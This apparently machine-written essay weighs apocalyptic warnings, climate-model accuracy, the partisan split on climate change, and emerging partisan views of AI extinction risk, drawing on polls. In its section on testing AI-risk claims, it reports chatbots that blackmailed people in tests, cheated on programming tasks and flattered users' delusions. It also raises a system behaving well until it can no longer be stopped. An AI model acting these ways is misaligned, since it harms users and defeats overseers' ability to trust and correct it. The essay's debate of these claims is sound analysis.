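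| Share that sounds prophetic | True warnings that do | False warnings that do | Chance that a prophetic-sounding warning is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of true, 80% of false | 60 | 720 | 60 / 780 = 7.7% |
| 20% of true, 80% of false | 20 | 720 | 20 / 740 = 2.7% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule:

Chance of being true = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the starting probability, t is the share of true warnings that sound prophetic, and f is the share of false ones that do. If t and f are equal, a prophetic style is not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

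So a prophetic style is strong evidence against a warning only if true warnings rarely sound prophetic. Nobody has measured how often they do, but true warnings of enormous dangers probably do quite often. An astronomer who had found a large asteroid on course for the Earth would have to announce a date, a sudden end and perhaps a few survivors. The first row of the table is therefore more realistic than the second.

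It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If you chose 10 per cent because most predictions of doom fail, you have already allowed for the failed prophecies, so the warning's resemblance to them is no reason to lower the figure further.

Even a 2.7 per cent chance of extinction could justify doing something, because with 8 billion people alive it amounts to 216 million deaths on average. But anyone can invent a danger with enormous stakes, so even a small probability needs some evidence behind it, and it makes sense to start with cheap measures. For example, after scientists concluded that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs, governments paid astronomers to look for others. The astronomers have found no large asteroid that is likely to hit us in the next hundred years.

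### Judging a claim by where it came from

One objection is that an idea's origin has no bearing on its truth. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of judging an idea's truth by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have that shape.

The origin of a belief does matter when we have to take somebody's word for it. If a researcher would expect an apocalypse whatever the evidence, because the story appeals to him, then his expectation is not evidence about AI. This argument is stronger than one based on resemblance, but it requires evidence that the researcher believed the story before he had reasons for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky are poor examples of this, since both worked on AI before they came to fear it, though a critic could say that Yudkowsky's early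 hopes for superhuman AI also resembled religious belief.

A warning's origin also matters less to people who can check its argument. A voter with an hour to spare may reasonably treat the warning's style as one clue among several, but someone who has studied the reasoning step by step has much better evidence and can mostly ignore the style.

### Nobody records a correct forecast of extinction

The failure of every past forecast of human extinction tells us very little about the next one, because nobody would have survived to record a correct forecast. If a hundred planets each had a prophet who predicted extinction, and half the prophets were right, the only people left to study the record would live on the fifty planets where the prophet was wrong. They would all conclude that such predictions never come true, although half of them did.

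Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, make a similar point about climate forecasts, writing that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure".

This excuse covers only forecasts of events that would leave nobody to record them. Most of the predictions on Landau-Taylor's list were about smaller disasters. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, survivors would have been able to confirm that he was right. The failure of his prediction therefore counts against his method, just as a failed forecast that the sea would flood a particular city by 2015 counts against the method that produced it. If a forecaster repeatedly gets such predictions wrong, we have good reason to doubt his forecasts of extinction too.

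### Do believers act as if they believed?

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, proposes another way to sort warnings. He thinks many people enjoy predictions of doom much as they enjoy a disaster film, without really believing them. He judges whether people believe a prediction by the evidence they rely on and how they act.

Levy cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide said that the end of the world was near, and 8 per cent expected it that December, when a Mayan calendar was due to reset. Few of them seem to have acted on this belief, for example by saying goodbye to their families or taking out large loans they expected never to repay. Even among the followers of William Miller, who preached that Christ would return in the 1840s, Levy finds only a few, mostly anecdotal, reports of people giving up their businesses.

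Levy thinks climate scientists pass this test. Well-funded critics eager to find mistakes scrutinize their evidence, and some of the scientists are anxious about the future or have decided not to have children. He also points out that few experts accepted Ehrlich's forecasts and, contrary to a popular myth, in the 1970s hardly any predicted an ice age. Most papers on the subject in that decade predicted warming. He says it is probably too soon to judge the experts who warn about AI.

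Hinton and Jacob Coxon, who both gave up jobs at leading AI companies, seem to mean what they say. But the heads of such companies keep building systems that they say could kill everyone. They may believe that somebody worse would otherwise build the systems, or they may not believe their own warnings.

The larger problem with judging a warning by people's behaviour is that sincere people can be wrong. Levy himself mentions that many members of failed doomsday groups became more fervent after the predicted date had passed. Landau-Taylor says that people frightened by popular stories of doom also decide against having children or stop saving for retirement. So a climate scientist with excellent evidence and a reader of sensational headlines could make the same choice. How people gather evidence is a better guide to whether they are right, because those who let opponents check their data are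 more likely to discover their mistakes.

### Doom without Christianity

Critics often say that warnings of climate collapse and AI extinction are leftovers of Christianity. Schliesser agrees that many elements of both clearly come from Christianity, but denies that scientific predictions of doom depend on it. The Stoics, whose school began about 300 years before Christ, thought that the world was repeatedly destroyed and renewed. Schliesser finds this idea in the Roman philosopher Seneca's book on comets, which treats the solar system as unstable.

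He suggests that astronomers who had read Seneca took up the problem after Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687. They had physical reasons to worry about colliding planets, and telescopes had shown what looked like impact marks all over the Moon. Their work on whether the solar system would remain stable led to much new mathematics, including advances in probability theory. Their fear would have sounded like a prophecy to anyone who didn't know the reasons for it, but calculation dispelled it.

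Landau-Taylor's history also gives little support to the religious explanation. In the 1860s some British intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public hardly noticed. He finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War, and he thinks the slaughter of the war changed people's minds. If Christianity were the main cause, that fear should have spread earlier, when people were more devout.

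### How have the climate models done?

A climate model's forecast can be wrong because its physics is wrong or because the modellers misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these errors. They compared each of 17 projections published since 1970 with the temperatures measured from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

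On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 were consistent with what happened. Four projected too much warming and three too little. The researchers then asked how much each model warmed for a given amount of "forcing", which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. They used this formula:

Warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

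ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the human-caused change in forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projects 1°C of warming from a 2-watt rise in forcing, but forcing rises by only 1 watt and the world warms by 0.5°C. The projected warming was twice the actual warming, but the formula gives 1.85°C for both the model and the real world, so the model's physics was right and the emissions assumption was wrong. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

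This is a good record, with some qualifications. Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent if the 95 per cent range for its difference from the measurements included zero, which is easier to achieve when the measurements are uncertain. Several models from the 1970s also produced accurate temperatures partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. The models left out the time it takes to heat the oceans, which made the projected warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow.

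James Hansen's 1988 projections are the best known. His middle scenario, which he thought perhaps the most plausible, projected more warming by 2017 than occurred. In a comparison updated in January 2026 by RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, measured temperatures were only slightly below that scenario.

The later models have a more mixed record. Zeke Hausfather examined three more generations in *Comparing climate models with observations*, published by Skeptical Science in December 2025. Models run in about 2004 match the warming since 1970 almost exactly, those from about 2011 warm roughly 10 per cent too fast, and the average of those from about 2020 warms nearly a quarter too fast. Some of the newest models respond very strongly to carbon dioxide, and modellers often leave out these "hot models".

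Over the past 18 years or so, however, the world has warmed faster than in at least 95 per cent of the runs from the two older generations of models. Hausfather suspects natural variation explains part of this but thinks it is too early to tell how much. RealClimate (2026) reports that the measured warming still falls within the range of the newest models once the unlikely ones are removed. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, covers a more worrying claim, that the hot models were right and existing policies will lead to 3.25°C of warming rather than 2.6°C.

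Sceptics have looked for errors in the opposite direction. In *Assessing the consistency between short-term global temperature trends in observations* (2013), Michaels and Knappenberger found that recent warming over periods of 5 to 15 years was near the bottom of the models' range. Under the models, a trend that low usually had a 5 to 20 per cent chance of occurring. This was a fair test, and continued slow warming would have been a serious problem for the models, but the gap largely disappeared in the following years. Hausfather attributes the gap partly to natural variation and partly to measurement errors as buoys replaced ships. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, the climate scientist Roy Spencer maintains that the models still get the temperature trend in the air above the tropics wrong because of how they handle clouds and water vapour.

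These disputes are about how fast the world is warming, which critics can measure in a way that they can't measure a prophet's claim that the end is near.

### Forecasts of climate catastrophe

Forecasts of climate catastrophe have a much worse record than forecasts of temperature, and we can't infer from an accurate temperature model whether governments will survive the warming. Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of a climate apocalypse made since 1970. According to their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong.

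The 11 forecasts made before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. Both averages are close to the 20 or 30 years that Landau-Taylor says the public will wait. About 43 per cent of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts, and other people did so in less than half of theirs. The forecasts that left it out were easier to find online, so the public tends to hear from the least careful forecasters.

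Their count of failed forecasts is less damning than it looks. They chose forecasts because they were apocalyptic, and everyone would know if one had come true, so we should expect all of them to have failed. Some were warnings that damage would become irreversible after a certain date. Prince Charles, now King Charles III, repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and then set a new date when the old one passed. Damage can become irreversible before anyone sees the result, so he wasn't necessarily wrong just because the date passed. Setting a new date without explaining what had changed is still a good reason to trust him less.

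Ehrlich has no such excuse, because he forecast famines that people could count. Yet he was a biologist writing about population, and his mistakes are little evidence about the physics of carbon dioxide. They should worry people who, like him, predict social collapse directly from a physical trend. Rode and Fischbeck see a problem with the same step in climate forecasts, because people can adapt. Seas may rise as forecast without causing a disastrous flood if a city has built a wall.

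### AI forecasts have missed in both directions

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that most people in the field were disappointed with what they had achieved in 25 years. Japan's government later spent about $850 million on the Fifth Generation project, a programme to develop intelligent computers, which ended in 1992 well short of its aims. Self-driving cars also arrived later than many people predicted.

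More recent forecasts have often been too cautious. In 2016, a computer beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, sooner than many experts had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated how well AI would do on several tests. These surprises don't prove that powerful AI is close, but they make the old failures a poor reason to think it must be far away.

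Forecasts of AI progress also can't show whether AI would kill us, just as accurate temperature forecasts can't show that civilisation will collapse. Critics say the people who warn about AI have made no real predictions on this question. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run a company whose work, their opponents say, will help destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They say a sound theory should also predict something about today's systems, and that without such predictions the argument is "more theology than science". They don't ask for proof from a hostile superintelligence, which nobody could provide.

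Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of existing chatbots that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or encouraged users' delusions. They say they would expect such behaviour if training produces strange and unintended goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human failings, which a system could have learned from human writing. They add that such behaviour is rare and that companies have made each generation of chatbots easier to control by finding and fixing faults.

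Their objection to the evidence is reasonable, but if they can explain any bad behaviour as human, then bad behaviour can't count against their view either. An observation tests a theory only against a rival that predicts something different. Systems that act on their own have disproved the claim that AI would always be a passive tool, but not the view of someone who expected such systems and thought engineers could control them.

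The two sides disagree about something people could observe. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become powerful gradually, so that engineers can learn from serious but non-fatal failures. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between systems too weak to kill everyone and systems too strong to stop, and they think any solution must work the first time it is tried on the stronger systems. If several generations of increasingly powerful AI resisted control in small ways and engineers fixed the problem each time, that would support Barnett and colleagues. It would not settle the matter, because a sufficiently capable system might behave well until people could no longer stop it.

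### What would count against each warning?

If carbon dioxide kept rising for 30 years while the world stopped warming, and neither volcanoes nor a weaker sun could explain it, the climate models would be wrong about something basic. Shorter periods are less useful because ordinary swings in the weather can hide the trend, and Hausfather considers 15 years the minimum for a reasonable comparison.

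Climate collapse is harder to test, but people could also observe some of the steps leading to it. Kemp and colleagues fear that failed harvests, conflict and financial crises would make one another worse. Evidence against this would be several major harvests failing in the same year while countries kept trading food and stayed at peace, and evidence for it would be a modest shortage leading to export bans and then to wars. One good outcome couldn't refute a claim that collapse is merely possible, but a long run of them should make people less worried.

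The AI warning would be weaker if progress stalled for many years despite much more computing power, or if more capable systems cheated less and accepted correction more readily, even when they couldn't tell that anyone was testing them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the warning, but only the early steps of its argument. Dated forecasts also make the warning easier to test. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, gave even odds that AI of roughly human ability would arrive by some year between 2028 and 2032, depending on the forecaster. If it hasn't arrived by the late 2030s, those forecasts will have been too early, although a late arrival could be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky refuses to give dates, so nobody can test his warning this way.

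Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendly behaviour from today's chatbots is not much evidence of what goes on inside them, because companies train them to seem friendly. That may be true, but bad behaviour can be a reason for alarm only if good behaviour is at least slightly reassuring. They can consistently say that bad behaviour is much more alarming than good behaviour is reassuring, because it is rarer. If they take that view, every year in which increasingly capable systems behave well should make them a little less certain.

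The best evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's warning would be a system clearly better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking that its operators could still switch off at any time. Both men think that building such a system to find out would kill everyone.

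## Did catastrophic language make climate change a partisan issue?

Polls show that most of the partisan division over climate change in the United States came before the talk of emergency and extinction, so this language can't have caused most of it. Even an accurate warning can do harm if half the public stops listening, and many people who dislike alarming climate messages think this happened when such talk turned Republicans against the whole subject.

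### How the gap opened

Gallup, an American polling company, has asked since 1997 when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the percentage of each party's supporters who said the effects had already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 46 | 47 | 1 (Republicans higher) |
| 2001 | about 60 | about 49 | 11 to 13 |
| 2008 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
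| 2010 | about 70 | 29 | 41 |
| 2013 | about 67 | 39 | about 28 |
| 2017 | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| 2018 | 82 | 34 | 48 |
| 2021 | 82 | 29 | 53 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

The table's figures for 1997 and 2008 come from *Climate-Change Views*, by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, and those for 2017 and 2018 come from ThinkProgress. The latest figures are from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The figures for 2001 and 2010 come from a study of Gallup's data by Dunlap and Aaron McCright. They put the 2001 gap at 11 points, while Gallup (2021) puts it at 13.

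There are no party figures on this question from before 1997, but a related question about environmental spending gives some idea. Dunlap reports that from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want more spending. Politicians also cooperated after James Hansen's testimony in 1988. Bills to limit emissions had many co-sponsors, and the first President Bush's administration was eager to work with Democrats on energy, according to Grist's *Poll*.

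Democrats account for most of the growth in the partisan gap since 1997. The share of Democrats who said warming had begun rose by 36 points, while the Republican share fell by 19. By 2008, the Democratic share had risen by 30 points and the Republican share had fallen by only 6. So for the first decade the gap grew mainly because Democrats became more worried, as in the earlier invented example of two parties.

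Republican opinion changed more on whether the news generally exaggerates the seriousness of global warming. In 1997, 34 per cent of Republicans thought it did. That share rose to 59 per cent in 2008 and 71 per cent in 2026, while the share of Democrats who thought so fell from 23 to 3 per cent. These figures are more relevant than those in the table to the claim that alarming messages drove Republicans away.

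The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 90 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans said that people are the main cause of warming, a gap of 62 points. The gap was 56 points in March 2026 on whether the federal government should do more about warming, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

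Year-to-year changes call for some caution. Gallup told ThinkProgress that only 23 per cent of the people in its 2018 poll called themselves Republicans. That is about 230 people in a poll of about a thousand, so the margin of error on their answers is at least 6 points either way. The share of Republicans who believe that warming has begun can also fall because believers leave the party. If 41 of every 100 Republicans believe it and ten of those 41 stop calling themselves Republicans, then 31 of the remaining 90 believe it, or 34 per cent. That would reproduce the whole fall between 2017 and 2018 without anyone changing their mind about the climate.

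### Which came first?

The gap had reached 35 points ten years before Greta Thunberg's school strike, the founding of Extinction Rebellion, and the "climate emergency" declarations of 2019. It jumped again between March 2017 and March 2018, before Thunberg's strike began in August 2018. Gallup's analysts linked that jump to Donald Trump, whose reversal of earlier climate policies had given Democrats "a greater sense of urgency" (Axios' *Poll* (2018)).

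In the eight years after that, when emergency language became common, the gap widened by 6 points, which is within the margin of error. The share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated barely changed, from 69 to 71 per cent. Pew, another polling organisation, has asked about federal action for a decade and has always found a gap of at least 51 points. So the language of 2018 and 2019 can't have started the division, and most of the widening had already happened by then.

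Catastrophic language may still have done some damage. *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming* (Norman, 2017) reported that 18 per cent of Republicans worried "a great deal" about global warming in 2017, and by 2026 that share had fallen to 6 per cent. If the tone had been calmer, Republicans might also have become more worried as heat waves and fires grew worse. We can't tell from polls whether a gap that stayed the same would otherwise have closed.

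Alarming language about climate change is older than the use of the word "emergency" for it. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, with its ten-year deadline, is a better candidate for an early cause of the partisan divide. Gallup's *Republican Skepticism Toward Global Warming Eases* (2013) describes the parties as "diverging sharply in 2006 and 2008". But a copy of Gallup's trend file at the Climate Advocacy Lab (2026) shows that the 2006 interviews took place on 13–16 March, two months before the film opened in American cinemas, so the film could have contributed to the 2008 divergence but not the 2006 one.

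Republicans' reaction to the film was also mixed. Between 1997 and 2008, the share who expected warming to seriously threaten them in their lifetimes rose from 21 to 29 per cent, with most of the rise coming after the 2006 poll. It fell to 18 per cent in 2013 and 12 per cent in 2026. A post on Big Think about Gallup's 2007 poll said that talk of a looming climate crisis continued to "activate" Democrats, but that partisanship outweighed it for most Republicans. On that reading, the message widened the gap by worrying Democrats, while most Republicans didn't react to it.

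The Toronto conference compared climate change to nuclear war even earlier, in 1988, and nine years later the parties still agreed. This is weaker evidence against a partisan effect than it looks, because many people may not have heard the warning. In January 1992, 44 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they understood the greenhouse effect not very well or not at all.

### Following the party, or fleeing the other one

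Most voters have no time to study climate science, so they rely on elite cues, which are signals from politicians and commentators they trust about what their side thinks. If elite cues caused the gap, politicians should have split before voters did, and Dunlap's account supports this. The parties' environmental voting records in Congress moved noticeably apart after Republicans won the House in 1994, and the public began to follow in the late 1990s. Gallup took its first reading in November 1997, a month before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. Around that time, conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh began attacking the treaty and the evidence for warming.

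*Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that combined many American polls to measure what changes public concern about the climate, a method associated with the sociologists Robert Brulle and Jason Carmichael. Statements by politicians influenced concern more than scientific papers or people's own observations of a changing climate did. These studies explain why the public as a whole worries more in some years than in others, but not why the two parties disagree.

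*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) tested whether cues cause the disagreement by comparing conservatives' doubts about climate change and evolution. Many American conservatives doubt both human-caused warming and evolution, but politicians argue much more about warming. If conservatives doubted climate science because they distrusted scientists in general, following the news should make little difference to either belief. Tesler found that news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. His survey experiment also suggested that Americans would be less sceptical about warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it.

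Two other political scientists, Merkley and Stecula, think Republican voters were mainly reacting against Democrats (*Party Cues in the News*, 2020). They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism and used software to count each party's signals in the news. Scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after signals from Democrats increased. They then ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more doubtful about it.

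The Breakthrough Institute's essay *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* gives more of their figures. At times, more than half of all news stories about climate change mentioned leading Democrats, while the share with messages from Republicans fell below a tenth. Between 90 and 100 per cent of the Democrats' messages supported climate science or climate policy. The Republicans' messages were vaguer, and during George W. Bush's presidency fewer than a fifth of them cast doubt on the science. In 2007 Gore appeared in nearly a quarter of network broadcasts about climate change and in more than half of the stories on Fox News.

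This is good evidence that the messenger matters, but it probably overstates the Democrats' share of the blame. Democrats talk about the climate most when they are trying to pass a law, so Republican voters hear from a party they dislike about a proposal they also dislike. A count of newspapers and television also leaves out talk radio, where Limbaugh had his audience. The 2025 review, of which Stecula is also a lead author, gives both parties a role. Republican leaders moved towards open denial after Kyoto, and Republican voters both followed their leaders and reacted against Gore.

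Republican politicians who tried to send the opposite signal have had little success. When John McCain, who had proposed limits on emissions, won the party's presidential nomination in 2008, Dunlap wondered whether he would change his supporters' minds. But the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 41 to 29 per cent over the next two years. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had advocated a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010. According to Stecuła and colleagues, Republican voters have moved towards the scientific consensus when their leaders did, but few leaders have done so.

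### How much did organised doubt contribute?

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced American climate scepticism to a handful of physicists with strong anti-socialist views. Think tanks and industry groups promoted the physicists' arguments, and journalists who wanted to seem balanced quoted them alongside mainstream scientists. Stecuła and colleagues cite an analysis of 91 organisations in this movement, which together raised just over $900 million a year. Much of the money was linked to fossil-fuel companies. Many of these groups also worked on other subjects, so they spent much less than $900 million a year on climate.

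Nobody seriously disputes that the campaign existed, but Merkley and Stecula think it mostly didn't reach voters. They found people and groups who denied climate science in no more than 25 per cent of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 per cent of their messages denied the science. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from almost 45 per cent of coverage in 1997 to about 10 per cent in 2014, while the partisan gap was growing.

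A contributor to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the essay replies that counting appearances underestimates the influence of people who cast doubt, because a confident performer with a good story will always persuade more people than a nervous scientist full of caveats.

A better answer is that the campaign didn't need to reach voters directly. Merkley and Stecula accept that it may have had an important influence on Republican politicians, and voters take cues from politicians. If so, organised doubt reached voters through elite cues, and newspapers are the wrong place to look for the campaign. It is much harder to measure how far Republican politicians believed the think tanks and how far they only found them useful.

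### Disliking the remedy

Republicans may also have come to doubt warming because they disliked the proposed remedies, a response known as solution aversion. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this explanation in four studies. In the best-known experiment, participants read a scientific forecast of how much temperatures would rise and then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. The researchers varied the policy and asked whether participants believed the forecast.

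Duke Today (2014) reports that when the policy was a carbon tax or some other form of regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said. When the policy relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology, 55 per cent did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. In the fourth study, people who favoured gun control showed a similar bias about crime, so this way of thinking isn't limited to conservatives.

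A 33-point difference is large, especially as both groups of Republicans had read the same science. It also helps explain the timing of the partisan split. Before Kyoto, people could accept that the planet was warming without committing themselves to much, but afterwards accepting it seemed to commit them to an international treaty and more expensive fuel.

The main difficulty for the theory is that Republicans also dislike some policies that ought to suit them. Carbon taxes and tradable permits let companies find the cheapest way to cut emissions, and many economists prefer them to detailed rules. But they are considerably less popular with Republicans than with Democrats. Supporters of the theory can reply that Republicans object to carbon taxes because they are taxes. Party loyalty also matters, since people in both parties like such policies more when told that their own party proposed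 them.

Solution aversion also suggests how catastrophic language could widen a partisan gap that it didn't create. An emergency seems to justify more drastic measures than a moderate problem does. A Republican who hears that civilisation has twelve years left may reasonably expect calls for new government powers and a lot of spending, and so has more reason to doubt the problem.

### Parties that disagree about everything

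American parties have moved apart on many subjects besides climate change. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* (2023) compares opinion on 24 issues over two decades. In 2003 the parties barely differed on whether the government had too much power or whether people's own income tax was fair. By 2023 they differed widely on both, and they had also moved apart on schools, immigration and foreign trade. Issues can therefore become partisan without warnings of human extinction.

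Part of the partisan gap on climate change therefore reflects a wider process called sorting, in which people's views on one issue increasingly match their party and their views on other issues. Consistent with this, McCright and Dunlap found that from 2001 to 2010 liberals and conservatives moved apart on climate change much as Democrats and Republicans did. Stecuła and colleagues add that by the mid-2000s the division was especially wide among highly educated people, who tend to know their party's position.

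Sorting can't be the whole explanation, because the gap barely grew on some issues, including the death penalty and same-sex marriage, while the gap on climate became one of the largest. Sorting also doesn't explain why conservatives were the ones who became sceptical. Protecting a familiar landscape from rapid change could easily have been a conservative cause, and Republicans long took pride in Theodore Roosevelt's national parks. A dislike of regulation explains some of this, and the influence of party leaders probably explains much of the rest.

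### Was it the message or the messenger?

All of these causes overlap with catastrophic language, so the effect of the language itself is hard to isolate. Gore, for example, was a former Democratic vice-president who predicted a catastrophe and wanted government action to prevent it. A Republican who turned off his film could have objected to his party, his prediction or his call for government action.

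A proper test of whether the language or the speaker's party matters would use four messages, with a Democrat and a Republican each giving a mild warning and a catastrophic one. Republicans would react the same way to both of the Democrat's warnings if only the speaker's party mattered, and would dislike the catastrophic warning equally from either speaker if only the language mattered. In the United States, many Democrats have given both kinds of warning, but very few Republicans have given the catastrophic kind. Researchers can fill that gap in an experiment, and those who study frightening messages can hold the speaker constant, but they cannot observe how the 2000s would have gone if Al Gore had been a Republican.

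Politicians also choose which messages their voters hear. A senator who wants to defeat a climate bill will quote an activist who says that billions of people will die, rather than the IPCC's range for future warming. Many Republicans therefore hear the most extreme climate messages quoted mockingly by a politician from their own party, so they get the message and the cue to reject it at the same time.

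Campaigners could reply that the senator would attack the bill anyway, and would have found something milder to mock if nobody had said anything extreme. This is probably true of politicians who had already chosen their side. But a ridiculous quotation is more useful to them than a sober one, so extreme language may still help them keep their voters sceptical, though how much it helps is unknown.

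The partisan divide may also have encouraged catastrophic language. By March 2018, 82 per cent of Democrats already thought warming had begun, and 96 per cent rejected the idea that the news exaggerated it. Activists and politicians who spoke of an emergency in 2019 therefore already had a receptive audience. A quarter of Americans now think climate change is likely to cause human extinction, according to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, and Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to expect catastrophes such as serious damage to the world economy. Catastrophic language may have produced those beliefs, or worried people may have looked for language that matched how they felt.

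### Countries that heard the same warnings

Other countries also heard catastrophic language about climate change but are less divided over it than the United States, which suggests that such language isn't enough to divide a public. Greta Thunberg was at least as famous in Europe, and Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency while the Conservatives were in government.

Stecuła and colleagues report that Germany's mainstream parties, on the right as well as the left, accept the scientific consensus and have helped lead the move to renewable energy. They find that partisan gaps are generally smaller where politicians are less divided. Conservatives in much of Western Europe are still more likely to dispute climate science than people on the left, but the gap is smaller than in the United States. In Tesler's comparison of countries, the United States was the only one where conservatives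 who took more interest in politics were more sceptical and liberals who did were more convinced.

Countries where climate opinion follows party lines tend to depend heavily on fossil fuels. Stecuła and colleagues name Australia and Brazil along with the United States, and in ten years of Australian polls, scepticism varied with support for conservative parties. Industries with a lot to lose from climate policy have more reason to fund doubt about climate change, and their workers have more reason to dislike the policy. The pattern therefore supports both explanations but doesn't show which matters more.

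Germany differs from the United States in many other ways, including an electoral system that usually forces parties to govern together, so the comparison can't prove that agreement among politicians kept the public united. Recent changes within Germany may be more informative. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) has grown and broken the agreement among the parties. If German voters now divide over the climate as AfD supporters adopt the party's view, that would be further evidence that voters follow elite cues, although some of those supporters probably doubted climate policy before they backed the party.

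## Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue?

AI risk has begun to become a partisan issue in the United States. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry that AI would end humanity, but by September 2026 liberals were much more likely to worry about it. The parties still agree on several questions about AI, and the widest gap in the polls below is less than half the gap on climate change.

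YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the clearest evidence of change. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. The gap had reversed and grown from 3 points to 17, almost entirely because more liberals were concerned. The early partisan gap on climate change grew in much the same way.

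The trend is different on a broader question. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the gap between the parties nearly closed between 2023 and June 2025, as the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell from 59 to 50 per cent and the Democratic share rose from 46 to 51.

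A year later the national figure was 52 per cent, the same as in 2023, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). But the share had risen from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fallen from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64.

### The polls of 2026

The news organisation Politico commissioned the most widely quoted poll, which the London firm Public First ran online with 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. In it, 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The share was 70 per cent among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent among those who voted for Donald Trump, according to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

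Commentators on both sides took this as near-agreement, which understates the gap. The conservative outlet Blaze News wrote that left and right "have the same fear", and a left-leaning writer, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, saw "little difference between Republicans and Democrats". The answers that Blaze News lists add up to 72 per cent on the left and 61 per cent on the right, a gap of 11 points. The reported totals are slightly lower, probably mostly because of rounding, and give a gap of 10 points. If the poll reached about 650 voters for each candidate, which is a guess, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points. The gap was wider on pausing development, which 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters favoured.

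Later that month, two more polls found larger partisan differences. In a YouGov poll on 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. But about eight in ten Americans, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

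Four months before the "too fast" result, the parties had nearly agreed on a similar question. In a poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The national figure was almost the same in both polls, at 65 and then 64 per cent. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, but the polls' methods differ too much to prove it. NORC selects its panel at random from the population, while YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up, and the questions were worded slightly differently.

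| Poll (2026) | Question | Left | Right | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
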